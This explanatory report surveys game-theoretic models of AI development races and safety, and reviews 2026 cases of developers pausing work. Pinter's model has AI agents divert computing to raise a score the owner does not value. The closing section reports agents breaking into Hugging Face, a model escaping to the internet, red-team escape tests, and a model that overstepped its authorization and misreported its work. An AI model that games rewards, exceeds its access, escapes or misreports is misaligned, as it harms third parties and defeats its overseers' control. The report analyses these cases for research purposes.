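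Better monitoring can make firms less willing to stop at once when trust is at an intermediate level. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by continuing until then. When both firms reason this way, stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium, and it becomes one again only when detection is faster still. In the main model, a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder. One reason is that firms in that model can restart, so a firm that slows down first can speed up again if its rival does not follow. A developer that could never rebuild its research team after a pause would have more reason to wait for confirmation that its rival had stopped.

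### More firms, slower safety and unknown risk

Both models have two firms. If three equally advanced firms are racing and one pauses, the danger stays the same, because the other two are still racing. One of those two may also pause if it expects the last firm, now alone in front, to stop. *Racing to Ruin* notes that, by the same reasoning, its upper limit on capability applies to any number of firms. But each firm must see the others stop and trust them to reason in the same way, and with more firms there are more ways for this to fail.

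A third firm can also end pacing later. Suppose two firms pace at the threshold while a third, 0.3 units behind, races and does not intend to pace. With g = 0.5, it reaches the threshold after 0.6 units of time, and the danger begins when it passes. The leaders' restraint only delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how society uses it.

In the main model, firms can't control the threshold's speed g, although real developers do much of the research that g represents. At a hazard of 0.9, always racing is the only one of the two equilibria that exists if g is below 0.1, and pacing is the only one that exists if g is above 0.55. A firm's reason to speed up safety research depends on which equilibrium it expects. If it expects racing to continue, a higher g is worth nothing to it, because the firms stay above the threshold and the hazard stays constant. If the firms are already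 pacing, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases each firm's value by 4%. If the same change moved them from racing to pacing, each firm's value would rise by 21%, but the rival would gain just as much without paying for the research.

Slower development could also slow safety research, because researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them. If g fell below 0.1 whenever the firms paced, pacing would be worth less than racing and the firms would stop pacing. Faster safety research does not always end racing either. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 3 for each unit of distance above the threshold. Always racing then remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, because the racers move above the threshold so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time.

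So far, the firms have also known exactly how dangerous it is to pass the threshold. Suppose instead that they think the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 1.8. The average is still 0.9, but racing forever is now worth 0.382, as much as with a known hazard of 0.62. Uncertainty around the same average makes racing more attractive because the firms expect most of their profits from racing to come in the case where it is harmless.

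Disagreement about the hazard does more damage than shared uncertainty. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.4, it expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it races whatever its rival does. A rival that thinks the hazard is 0.9 will then race too, although it would have paced with a rival that shared its estimate.

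## Models with very many developers

Pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm watches the other. With many firms, tracking every rival becomes unmanageable. If 50 firms can each be at any of ten capability levels, the industry has 10<sup>50</sup> possible states, and a Markov strategy has to specify what a firm does in each one. Models with very many players avoid this problem by assuming that each player is too small to affect the aggregate. A firm then needs to know only its own position and how the industry as a whole will change.

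### From a few firms to a continuum

Suppose each of n developers chooses an output x to maximise

(10 − average output) × x − x²/2.

The term in brackets is the price and x²/2 is the cost of production. The average includes the developer's own output, so each extra unit it sells lowers the price by 1/n. In equilibrium every developer sells 10/(2 + 1/n).

As n grows, a single developer's effect on the price shrinks to zero. In the limit there is a continuum of developers, and each takes the price as given. Each sells the amount x at which the cost of one more unit, which is also x, equals the price. Since all developers sell the same amount, the price is 10 − x, so each sells 5.

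| Developers | Output of each | Price | Extra profit from allowing for one's own effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 2.9% |
| 50 | 4.95 | 5.05 | 0.04% |
| Continuum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |

The last column shows the fraction by which a developer could raise its profit by accounting for its own effect on the price when all the others sell 5. This gain is 1/(n(n + 2)), so it shrinks roughly with the square of the number of developers. With 50 developers, each loses almost nothing by ignoring its effect on the price. With five, each loses only 2.9% of its profit, but the continuum model's price prediction is about 8% too low.

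The market in this example grows in proportion to the number of developers, so profits do not vanish as they did when 100 buyers competed for the same supply of chips. Economists have studied Cournot competition with a continuum of firms since at least the 1980s, as *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) notes.

### A mean field game

A mean field game adds time and chance to this setting. *A Mean Field Game Approach to Equilibrium Pricing with Market Clearing Condition* (2020) credits the idea to two groups of mathematicians: Lasry and Lions, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines. The name comes from physics, where the average behaviour of many particles is often easier to describe than the path of any one.

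*A mean-field game approach to price formation in electricity markets* (Gomes and Saúde, 2018) derives the price of electricity when many battery owners buy it when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The same equations can describe many small AI firms that buy and resell chips.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t, T | the current month, and the last month of the plan |
| x | the number of chips a firm holds |
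| a | the number of chips it buys per month (negative if it sells) |
| p(t) | the price of a chip |
| Q(t) | the number of new chips that suppliers deliver per firm per month |
| c | how quickly the cost of installing chips rises with the speed of buying |
| k, z | how much a firm loses by missing its target for month T, and the target itself |
| ε | the size of random changes in each firm's holdings |
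| u(x, t) | the lowest cost a firm with x chips can expect from month t to the end |
| m(x, t) | the share of firms with x chips in month t (strictly, a density) |

Each firm pays p(t)a for chips and ca²/2 for installing them each month, then k(x − z)²/2 at the end for missing its target. Choosing a at every moment to minimise the expected total is an optimal control problem. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation solves it by working backwards from month T:

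−∂u/∂t = ε ∂²u/∂x² − (p + ∂u/∂x)²/(2c).

The first term on the right is the effect of random changes on future costs, and the second is what the firm saves by trading well. Another chip normally lowers future costs, so −∂u/∂x is what the chip is worth to the firm. The best rate of buying is

a = (−∂u/∂x − p)/c.

A firm therefore buys when a chip is worth more to it than the price and sells when it is worth less.

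The Fokker–Planck equation works forwards from the first month and tracks the whole population:

∂m/∂t = ε ∂²m/∂x² − ∂(am)/∂x.

The ε term spreads firms out as luck affects them differently, and the last term moves them along as they buy and sell. Finally, average purchases must equal supply at every moment:

∫ a(x, t) m(x, t) dx = Q(t).

Firms need to know future prices to plan their purchases, but those prices depend on what all the firms plan to buy. An equilibrium is a path of prices such that, if every firm expects those prices and plans accordingly, the firms' total purchases equal the supply at those prices. Gomes and Saúde prove that such a path exists. Finding one can be harder, and *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (2025) warns that unreliable computation can make policy conclusions misleading.

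With these costs, Gomes and Saúde's solution for the price is

p(t) = k(z − x̄ − K) − cQ(t),

where x̄ is the average number of chips at the start and K is the total supply per firm over the whole period. Suppose firms start with 10 chips on average, want 30 after 12 months, and suppliers deliver one chip per firm per month. If k = 1 and c = 2, the average firm ends 8 chips short of its target, and the price is 8 − 2 = 6.

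If every firm raises its target to 40, the price jumps to 16 and the average firm gets no extra chips, because supply has not changed. If suppliers instead announce three more chips per firm for the final months, the price falls to 3 immediately, before the chips arrive. Firms with few chips buy faster than the rest. Without random changes, a firm that starts with 3 chips buys 1.5 a month, while one that starts with 24 buys none.

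### When there is only one equilibrium

A fixed point is a more useful prediction if there is only one. Lasry and Lions gave a condition that ensures this. Let f(x, m) be the payoff from choice x when m is the distribution of everyone's choices. For any two distributions m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, the condition requires that

∫ [f(x, m<sub>1</sub>) − f(x, m<sub>2</sub>)] (m<sub>1</sub> − m<sub>2</sub>) dx ≤ 0.

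This condition, called monotonicity, means that choices must on average become less rewarding as they become more common. Suppose m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> were both equilibria. Players at m<sub>1</sub> would do at least as well with their own choices as with those of m<sub>2</sub>, and vice versa. Adding the two inequalities shows that the integral cannot be negative. If it is negative whenever two distributions differ, there can be at most one equilibrium.

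Crowding through prices tends to satisfy the condition. In the output example, the integral equals minus the square of the difference between the two averages, so any two equilibria must have the same average and therefore the same price. Each firm has only one best response to that price, so the two equilibria are the same. In the battery model, Gomes and Saúde prove that the price path is unique if holdings change randomly. Without randomness, it is unique if the costs of holding too much or too little energy are convex, meaning that each further unit of excess or shortfall adds at least as much cost as the one before.

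Standards that reward conformity can violate the condition, because complying becomes more attractive as more developers comply. In the earlier tipping-point example, which has more than one equilibrium, the integral is positive, at 10 times the squared difference in adoption. Crowding can cancel this effect. If auditors were scarce enough that their fees rose by 12 as adoption went from none to all, the integral would be negative again. The equilibrium would then be unique but undesirable, because nobody would adopt the standard.

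A model that violates the condition can still have only one equilibrium. Suppose customers in the output example value a product more when others also use it, and this adds 1.5 times the average output to the price. The price is then 10 plus half the average output, which violates the condition. Each developer's best response is to sell an amount equal to the price, so the only equilibrium has an average output of 20.

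### Common shocks and major players

Random events average out across many firms only if they affect each firm independently. If the holdings of 10,000 firms each vary by about 20 chips for unrelated reasons, the average holding varies by only about 0.2 chips. A fire at a chip factory affects every buyer, so adding more buyers does not average out its effect.

In the chip example, suppose firms know they will learn after six months whether supply for the remaining six months will be 0.5 or 1.5 chips per firm per month, with equal probability. The price is 6 until the news arrives, as before, and then jumps to 10 or falls to 2. Firms can no longer plan for a single path of prices, and the equilibrium has to specify a price for every possible piece of news. In Gomes and Saúde's model, everyone knows the supply in advance. *A random-supply Mean Field Game price model* (2021) extends this kind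 of model to uncertain supply.

A major player is one that remains large however many small players there are. Suppose one developer accounts for 40% of the average in the output example, and a continuum of small developers accounts for the rest. The large developer sells 3.79 relative to its size, because it knows that its output affects the price. The small ones sell 5.30, and the price is 5.30 instead of 5. If everyone sold 5, as in the continuum model without a major player, the large developer could raise its profit by 8.9% by selling less. Adding more small developers would not reduce this gain, because it depends on the large developer's share of the market.

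The small firms also react to the large one. If the large firm commits to its output first, it sells 4.17, because the small firms would partly fill any gap it left. A mean field game with a major player therefore needs a separate control problem for that player. The small firms have to plan for whatever the major player might do, and its unexpected decisions are common shocks to them.

*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that many industries have a few leading firms and a large fringe of small ones, so treating every firm as small is unreliable. One remedy, by Ifrach and Weintraub, is to track each leading firm separately and describe the fringe with a few summary numbers, such as its total capacity.

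### When shared risk weakens price discipline

Price crowding and shared risk have opposing effects in a model by Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). The model assumes a continuum of firms, but AI systems make the crucial choice. Each firm gives its computing capacity to an AI agent, a system that acts without step-by-step instructions. The agent can use the capacity for the firm's work or divert some of it to raising a score that the owner does not value, for instance by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with this score.

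If all agents divert more, firms have less useful computing and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Because useful computing is scarcer and labour is cheaper, one more unit of useful computing adds more to profit, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline, and it makes diversion a strategic substitute.

Diversion also raises the probability of a common loss, which destroys part of every firm's income but leaves the agents' scores intact. As the loss becomes more likely, an agent can expect less profit from useful work, so the score becomes more attractive by comparison. Diversion by some agents therefore encourages diversion by others, which makes it a strategic complement.

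Pinter compares the two feedbacks with a number, Γ. A slight rise in diversion lowers the share of profits that firms expect to keep. It also makes useful work more rewarding relative to the score, leaving the common loss aside. Γ is the percentage fall in that share divided by the percentage rise in that relative reward. If Γ is above 1, the risk feedback is stronger.

There is only one equilibrium if the probability of a loss is held fixed, but there can be three if it depends on diversion. The table shows an extreme example from the paper, in which a loss destroys 99% of income. The last two columns follow from Pinter's formulas.

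| Equilibrium | Capacity diverted | Probability of a common loss | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 14% | 0.6 |
| Middle | 35% | 83% | 1.4 |
| High | 87% | 99% | 0.4 |

The middle equilibrium is fragile. If the agents expect slightly more diversion than 35%, their best responses add up to more diversion still.

Firms may also install too much computing capacity, because each ignores its contribution to the common risk and the effect of all firms expanding together, which raises wages, makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. In one example, firms install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries the result can reverse, because expansion in one makes the other's product relatively scarce and valuable, which can draw the other industry's agents back to useful work. Pinter gives an example in which a small charge on computing capacity raises welfare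 in one industry and lowers it in the other.

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four large language models for parameter values, three times each. All twelve sets of central values gave a single equilibrium, with 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. The feedback from risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. These figures are weak evidence because the language models guessed the inputs, and the low level of diversion was largely one of those inputs. Values within the ranges from one language model can also produce three equilibria.

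Pinter also drops the assumption that each agent is too small to matter, by letting one controller direct the agents of many firms, as could happen if the firms all used the same AI provider. A large controller weighs the wage savings that diversion brings its firms against the risk to their income. By Pinter's formula, the risk to income is about 36 times as large as the wage savings at the low equilibrium in the table, so concentrated control would reduce diversion. With the language models' central values, the wage savings are more than four times as large as the risk to income in every case, so concentrated control would increase diversion.

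### Which firms the method fits

There seems to be no published mean field game whose players are AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists its two-player race as a limitation. Artola Velasco and colleagues allow any finite number of providers, but each takes account of what the others offer.

The gap makes sense for frontier developers. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) works out when a continuum of firms is a good approximation to a large but finite industry. The approximation requires that no firm becomes dominant and that no shocks are common to all firms. Dominance is unlikely if a firm already far ahead gains less from a further advance, and if learning from experience also has diminishing returns. If profits instead grow exponentially with capability, as Fudenberg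 and Koh assume, the leading firm gains most from advancing further, and the industry tends to concentrate.

Treating developers as a continuum causes a larger error for shared danger than for prices. Suppose each of n developers would lose 100 in a common disaster and can take a precaution that costs 1. If all of them take it, the probability of disaster falls by 10 percentage points, with each contributing equally. Each developer's precaution then reduces its own expected loss by 10/n. With five developers the reduction is 2, which exceeds the cost, so each would take the precaution even if nobody else did. A continuum model assumes that a single developer has no effect on the probability, so it would wrongly predict that none of the five takes the precaution.

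If the danger depends on the most advanced firm, the approximation is unreliable however many firms there are. When the leader among 1,000 firms advances by one unit, the average rises by only 0.001, but the maximum rises by a full unit. Pinter avoids this problem by making risk depend on total diversion.

The firms that build products on frontier models are a better match, since there are many of them and most are small. *Ranking Quantilized Mean-Field Games with an Application to Early-Stage Venture Investments* (Foguen Tchuendom, Firoozi and Breton, 2025) models a related case, in which an investor will fund only a fixed share of start-ups, say the top 10%, in the next round. A start-up's value depends on its effort, the investor's support and luck. The start-ups affect one another through the value needed to reach the top 10%. If they all increase their effort equally, that value rises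 too, and no more of them get funded.

Foguen Tchuendom and colleagues first treat the bar as known and find a start-up's best effort, then look for a bar that those efforts would produce. In one version, each start-up aims to finish exactly at the bar. They prove that this version has a unique solution, and that its strategies are nearly a Nash equilibrium when the number of start-ups is large but finite. In the more natural version, start-ups only have to reach the bar. They solve that version numerically, but whether its solution is unique is still an open question.

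Players may not be interchangeable even when there are very many of them. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, compared a mean field game with the recorded behaviour of a large population of AI agents. The model could not account for a few influential agents, who were not interchangeable with the rest. Among the others, differences in belief explained more of the pattern than interaction did. Companies may behave differently from these agents, but the finding is a reason not to assume that firms acting at the same time are influencing one another.

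Suppose a safety measure costs 6 and protects a firm from a fine of 10. Firms' estimates of the chance that the regulator will enforce the rule range evenly from 0 to 100%, so the 40% of firms whose estimate is above 60% adopt the measure. If the fine doubles, the threshold falls to 30%, and another 30% of firms adopt the measure at once. This could look like an industry passing a tipping point, although no firm's payoff depends on what the others do.

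Small firms that build on frontier models also face common shocks from the few developers that supply them. When OpenAI and Anthropic launched their cheaper models in September, costs changed for many of their customers on the same day. A realistic mean field model of the industry would therefore treat the leading developers as major players, each with its own strategy, and use a continuum only for the firms that buy from them.

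## Developers who imitate one another

A firm in a mean field game has to forecast prices for its whole planning period, but a player in evolutionary game theory only has to follow a simple strategy, such as always taking precautions, and occasionally compare its earnings with another player's. If the other player earns more, the first will probably copy that player's strategy. Biologists use the same mathematics for animals, where a successful behaviour spreads because the animals that show it leave more offspring.

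### How a strategy spreads

Suppose a share x of a large population plays safe and the rest play unsafe. If f<sub>safe</sub> and f<sub>unsafe</sub> are the average payoffs of the two strategies, the replicator dynamics describe how x changes:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f<sub>safe</sub> − f<sub>unsafe</sub>).

Safe play spreads as long as it earns more than unsafe play. The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly everyone plays the same way, because there are few players to copy or few left to switch. Any stable resting point of this process is a Nash equilibrium, so imitation can bring players to an equilibrium that none of them has calculated.

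Luck matters in a smaller population. In the models below, a player earning f<sub>A</sub> that looks at another earning f<sub>B</sub> copies it with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−β(f<sub>B</sub> − f<sub>A</sub>)</sup>),

where β measures how closely imitation follows success. If β is 0.1, a player copies a rival that earns 10 more about 73% of the time. If β is 0, it tosses a coin. Players also try a random strategy now and then, so the population never settles for good, and the prediction is the share of time it spends in each state.

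### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to an AI race. In each round, two developers sell their current products and split the benefit b in proportion to their speeds. Safe play costs c and has a speed of 1. Unsafe play costs nothing and has a speed v greater than 1. The race takes W rounds at the safe speed. The first developer to finish wins a prize B, and the two split it equally if they tie. A developer that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability q, and one that plays unsafe half the time loses everything with probability q/2.

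In a round between two safe developers, each earns b/2 − c. If only one is safe, it earns b/(v + 1) − c and its rival earns vb/(v + 1). Two unsafe developers earn b/2 each. With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, the payoffs per round are as follows.

| Own choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Without the prize or the disaster, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones, so there would be no dilemma. With a prize of 10,000 for a race of 100 rounds, and q set to 0.6, two safe developers earn an average of 51 each per round played, and two unsafe ones earn 31 each. When an unsafe developer faces a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 61 and the safe one earns 0.6, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Even if 90% of developers are safe, the average safe developer earns 46 and the average unsafe one earns 58, so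 unsafe play spreads until every developer is unsafe.

At q = 0.7, an unsafe developer earns only 46 against a safe rival, so safe play can sustain itself once more than 81% of developers play safe.

Two formulas summarise these results when the prize is much larger than the income from products. Two unsafe developers each win half the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − q, so safe play earns developers more on average if q is above 1 − 1/v. Whether safe play spreads depends on the tipping point. Chance keeps moving the population between the safe and unsafe states, and the population spends most of its time in the one that is harder to leave. This is the safe state if safe play earns more than unsafe play when half the population uses each. In that mix, a safe developer wins a quarter of the prize on average, while an unsafe one wins three quarters,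 v times as fast and with probability 1 − q of keeping it. Safe play therefore spreads if q is above 1 − 1/(3v).

| Disaster risk, with v = 1.5 | Which earns developers more | Which spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play |

Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should enforce safety only in the middle range. Developers are careful anyway above that range, and enforcement would do harm below it. At q = 0.2, for example, enforcement would cut each developer's average earnings from 62 to 51.

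That harm depends on measuring welfare as the developers' own earnings, averaged per round. If each disaster also cost outsiders more than 53 on the same scale, about what a safe developer earns per round, enforcing safety at q = 0.2 would be worthwhile. Averaging per round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can start another race at once. If there is only one race, total earnings matter instead. Two safe developers then earn 5,100 each and two unsafe ones earn 5,133(1 − q) each, so safe play is better for them at any risk above 0.65%.

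### Long races and larger groups

If the prize is very far away, developers depend on their products for income. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − q), so unsafe play earns more whenever the risk q is below 50%. Han and colleagues add a third strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. This strategy achieves little in a short race, where losing one round is enough to lose the prize. In a long race it does well and spreads at any risk above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers therefore end up more careful than their joint earnings justify.

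The same can happen if customers sometimes discover unsafe play and refuse to buy. If they discover it half the time, safe play spreads at every level of risk, even though at q = 0.2 two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each and two safe ones 1 each. Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. But the precautions in this example use up half of a safe developer's income. If nobody discovers unsafe play, it pays better than safe play at risks below 50% when precautions cost 1, but only at risks below 5% when they cost 0.1.

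More teams make a short race more dangerous, as they usually do in the one-shot race. With five teams, safe play has the higher payoff but unsafe play spreads when the risk is between 33% and 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others. Making safe developers share the losses from a rival's disaster hardly changes a short race, since they would lose anyway. In a long race, it makes caution less attractive. If the safe rival loses everything too, the strategy that starts safe spreads only above 50% risk instead of 25%.

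### Networks, punishments and rewards

The models so far assume that every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the developers on networks and simulated the same race. On a square grid, where each developer races against its four neighbours, the results changed little. On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many rivals and most developers have few, unsafe play became rarer at almost every combination of risk and speed.

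The payoffs at q = 0.6 may explain this. An unsafe hub earns 61 from each safe rival but only 31 from each rival that copies it. A safe hub earns 51 from each rival that copies it, so it remains worth copying. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms. The result is less reassuring about the leading developers. They all compete with one another, so their network is closer to the fully connected one, where unsafe play is most common.

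Developers might also discipline one another. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let a safe developer slow down a rival that has just played unsafe, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both of them, the unsafe developer never wins the prize. If the prize is also large, safe developers who punish take over whenever q is above 1 − 1/v. This is exactly the range in which safe play has the higher payoff, so the dilemma disappears.

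Few developers could stop a rival completely, and fewer would halt their own work to do it. Punishment can also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards avoid this problem in the model. A safe developer gives up some speed to help another safe one, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. If each starts at a speed of 1, gives up 0.1 and gains 0.3 from the other's help, both move at 1.2 without neglecting safety.

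### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each represented a company and raced once against another participant, with the payoffs in the first table above. A safe choice moved a player 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.

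The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind faced no such risk and kept the earnings from each round.

If each player is either always safe or always unsafe, the equilibria change at maximum risks of 0.515 and 0.921. Two safe players each expect a payoff of 59, and a safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4. An unsafe player's payoff depends on the risk.

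| Maximum risk | Unsafe player facing a safe one | Two unsafe players, each | Share of safe players above which safety spreads | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | It never spreads | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

Below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play unsafe, and above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria, and the replicator dynamics lead to one or the other depending on how much of the population starts out safe. At 60%, a large share must start out safe for safety to spread to everyone, while at 90% a very small share is enough. The participants behaved almost identically at these two levels.

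Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, chose unsafe significantly more often than the others.

The clearest pattern, which came from analyses not planned in advance, was that the odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

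The effect in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is less certain. After a round in which both players were safe, each step behind went with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen unsafe, being ahead went with more unsafe play instead. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so position is partly a result of earlier choices, and the figures cannot show that being behind caused anyone to take risks.

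Fernández Domingos and Han then added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these added, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A player who is unsafe once and then copies a safe rival wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of losing everything is only 10%. The equilibrium at 90% is to start safe and then copy. Against an unsafe rival, this leaves the player permanently half a step behind, which is an advantage when only winners can suffer a disaster but would not help in a catastrophe that ruined everyone.

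With strong imitation, this model predicts that unsafe play falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%. People behaved very differently. To fit the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set β at 0.01 and add frequent random changes of strategy. At that value, a player copies a rival that earns 50 more only 62% of the time. The fit is weak evidence for imitation, because a model with so much noise predicts fairly close to 50% unsafe play in every group.

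### Language models in the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared them with the participants in the first experiment. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

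Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, averaged 54%, close to the human figure, but its sequences of choices were different. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns, people used every pattern, whereas more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. Claude Opus 5 used only two. It almost always chose unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which earns the pair the most. A single sentence in the instructions telling a model to be bold instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, made almost no difference.

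In races between AI players only, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither shows the steady rise with group size that Han and colleagues' model would suggest. But each model ran only ten races at each group size and risk level, and the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but this order reversed when it was instructed to be bold.

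It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this full test for the seven models in the comparison, some of which are much more capable.

### From the laboratory to the firm

In the experiment, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% changed the equilibrium but not the players' choices, which is evidence against the idea that players work out the equilibrium. The experiment also suggests that one player's risk-taking encourages another's, even when the risk falls only on the person who takes it.

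The experiment is much weaker evidence of how careful a developer would be. The prize was £2, the session took about 20 minutes, and nobody had to answer to a board, a regulator or customers. All the participants had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made them act less safely than they would have alone. Comparing people with and without a rival would test that directly. An experiment in which groups of executives decided together for larger stakes would be closer to the situation of real firms, though it would still not involve a disaster that could harm strangers.

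The experiment also did not test whether people copy successful strategies. Each person raced once and saw only one rival, so nobody could learn which strategies worked and use them in a later race. Participants instead responded to their rival's last move, as developers sometimes do. Within a day of Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI matched it, before it could have known whether the promise would be beneficial.

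Real firms that imitate their rivals would also overlook the risk of rare disasters. In the models, players compare expected payoffs, which already include this risk, but a real firm can see only what has happened to its rivals so far. If three developers each take an independent 10% risk of disaster, there is a 73% chance that none of them has one, and a firm watching them would conclude that carelessness is a successful strategy.

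Imitation also works poorly when there are only a few developers, because a developer never races against itself, so in a small group a safe developer meets relatively more unsafe rivals. Under Han and colleagues' formulas, safety spreads in a short race only if the risk exceeds 78% with 100 developers, 87% with four and 90% with three. With two, safety never spreads, however high the risk. Suppose the risk is 90% and two safe developers earn 51 each. If one switches to unsafe play, its expected payoff falls to 15, but its rival's falls to 0.6. The rival then copies the developer that earns more, and both end up with 8. A developer that calculated its best response would have stayed safe, and so would one that only compared its earnings with its own past earnings.

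Leading developers employ people to make strategic calculations, and there are too few of these developers for success to spread by trial and error. Imitation more plausibly describes the many smaller firms that build on their models. These firms can watch hundreds of competitors, and they can fail without causing the whole industry to fail.

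## Where the assumptions fail

Most of the models assume that safety always slows a developer down, that developers agree on the size of the risk, that each pursues only profit, that people can measure safety, and that governments set the rules without taking part in the game. None of these assumptions is quite true. The best test of how much that matters came in 2026, when several developers stopped or delayed work that might have made them money.

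### What developers held back in 2026

| Developer and date | What it held back | Stated reason | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | A break-in by its agents, and signs that its Astra model might be a critical cyber risk | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Alignment and security work | Released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
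| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Launched cheaper models on 22 September |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not keep well enough to its instructions | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Meta, "several months" | Muse | "Safety and security" | Described the delay on 15 September |

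During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause that followed in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the break-in. Anthropic took in that much every three hours in the second quarter. The delay may have cost OpenAI far more, but work on its customer products continued.

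Liability and reputation are enough to explain this pause. A break-in at another company can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. OpenAI is also raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so a scandal that cut that by 1% would cost its owners $12.5 billion. Anthropic had similar reasons to act, since its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. It announced its pause on 31 August and released a new model the next day.

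The September pause ended after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI let teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, more than a quarter of the roughly three months that a leading model is now likely to stay in first place. A racing firm would be reluctant to lose that much time, though it might do so to avoid a worse interruption later.

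OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Few businesses would want to buy such an assistant, so the decision also protected OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI released the replacement less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's best on one test at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November.

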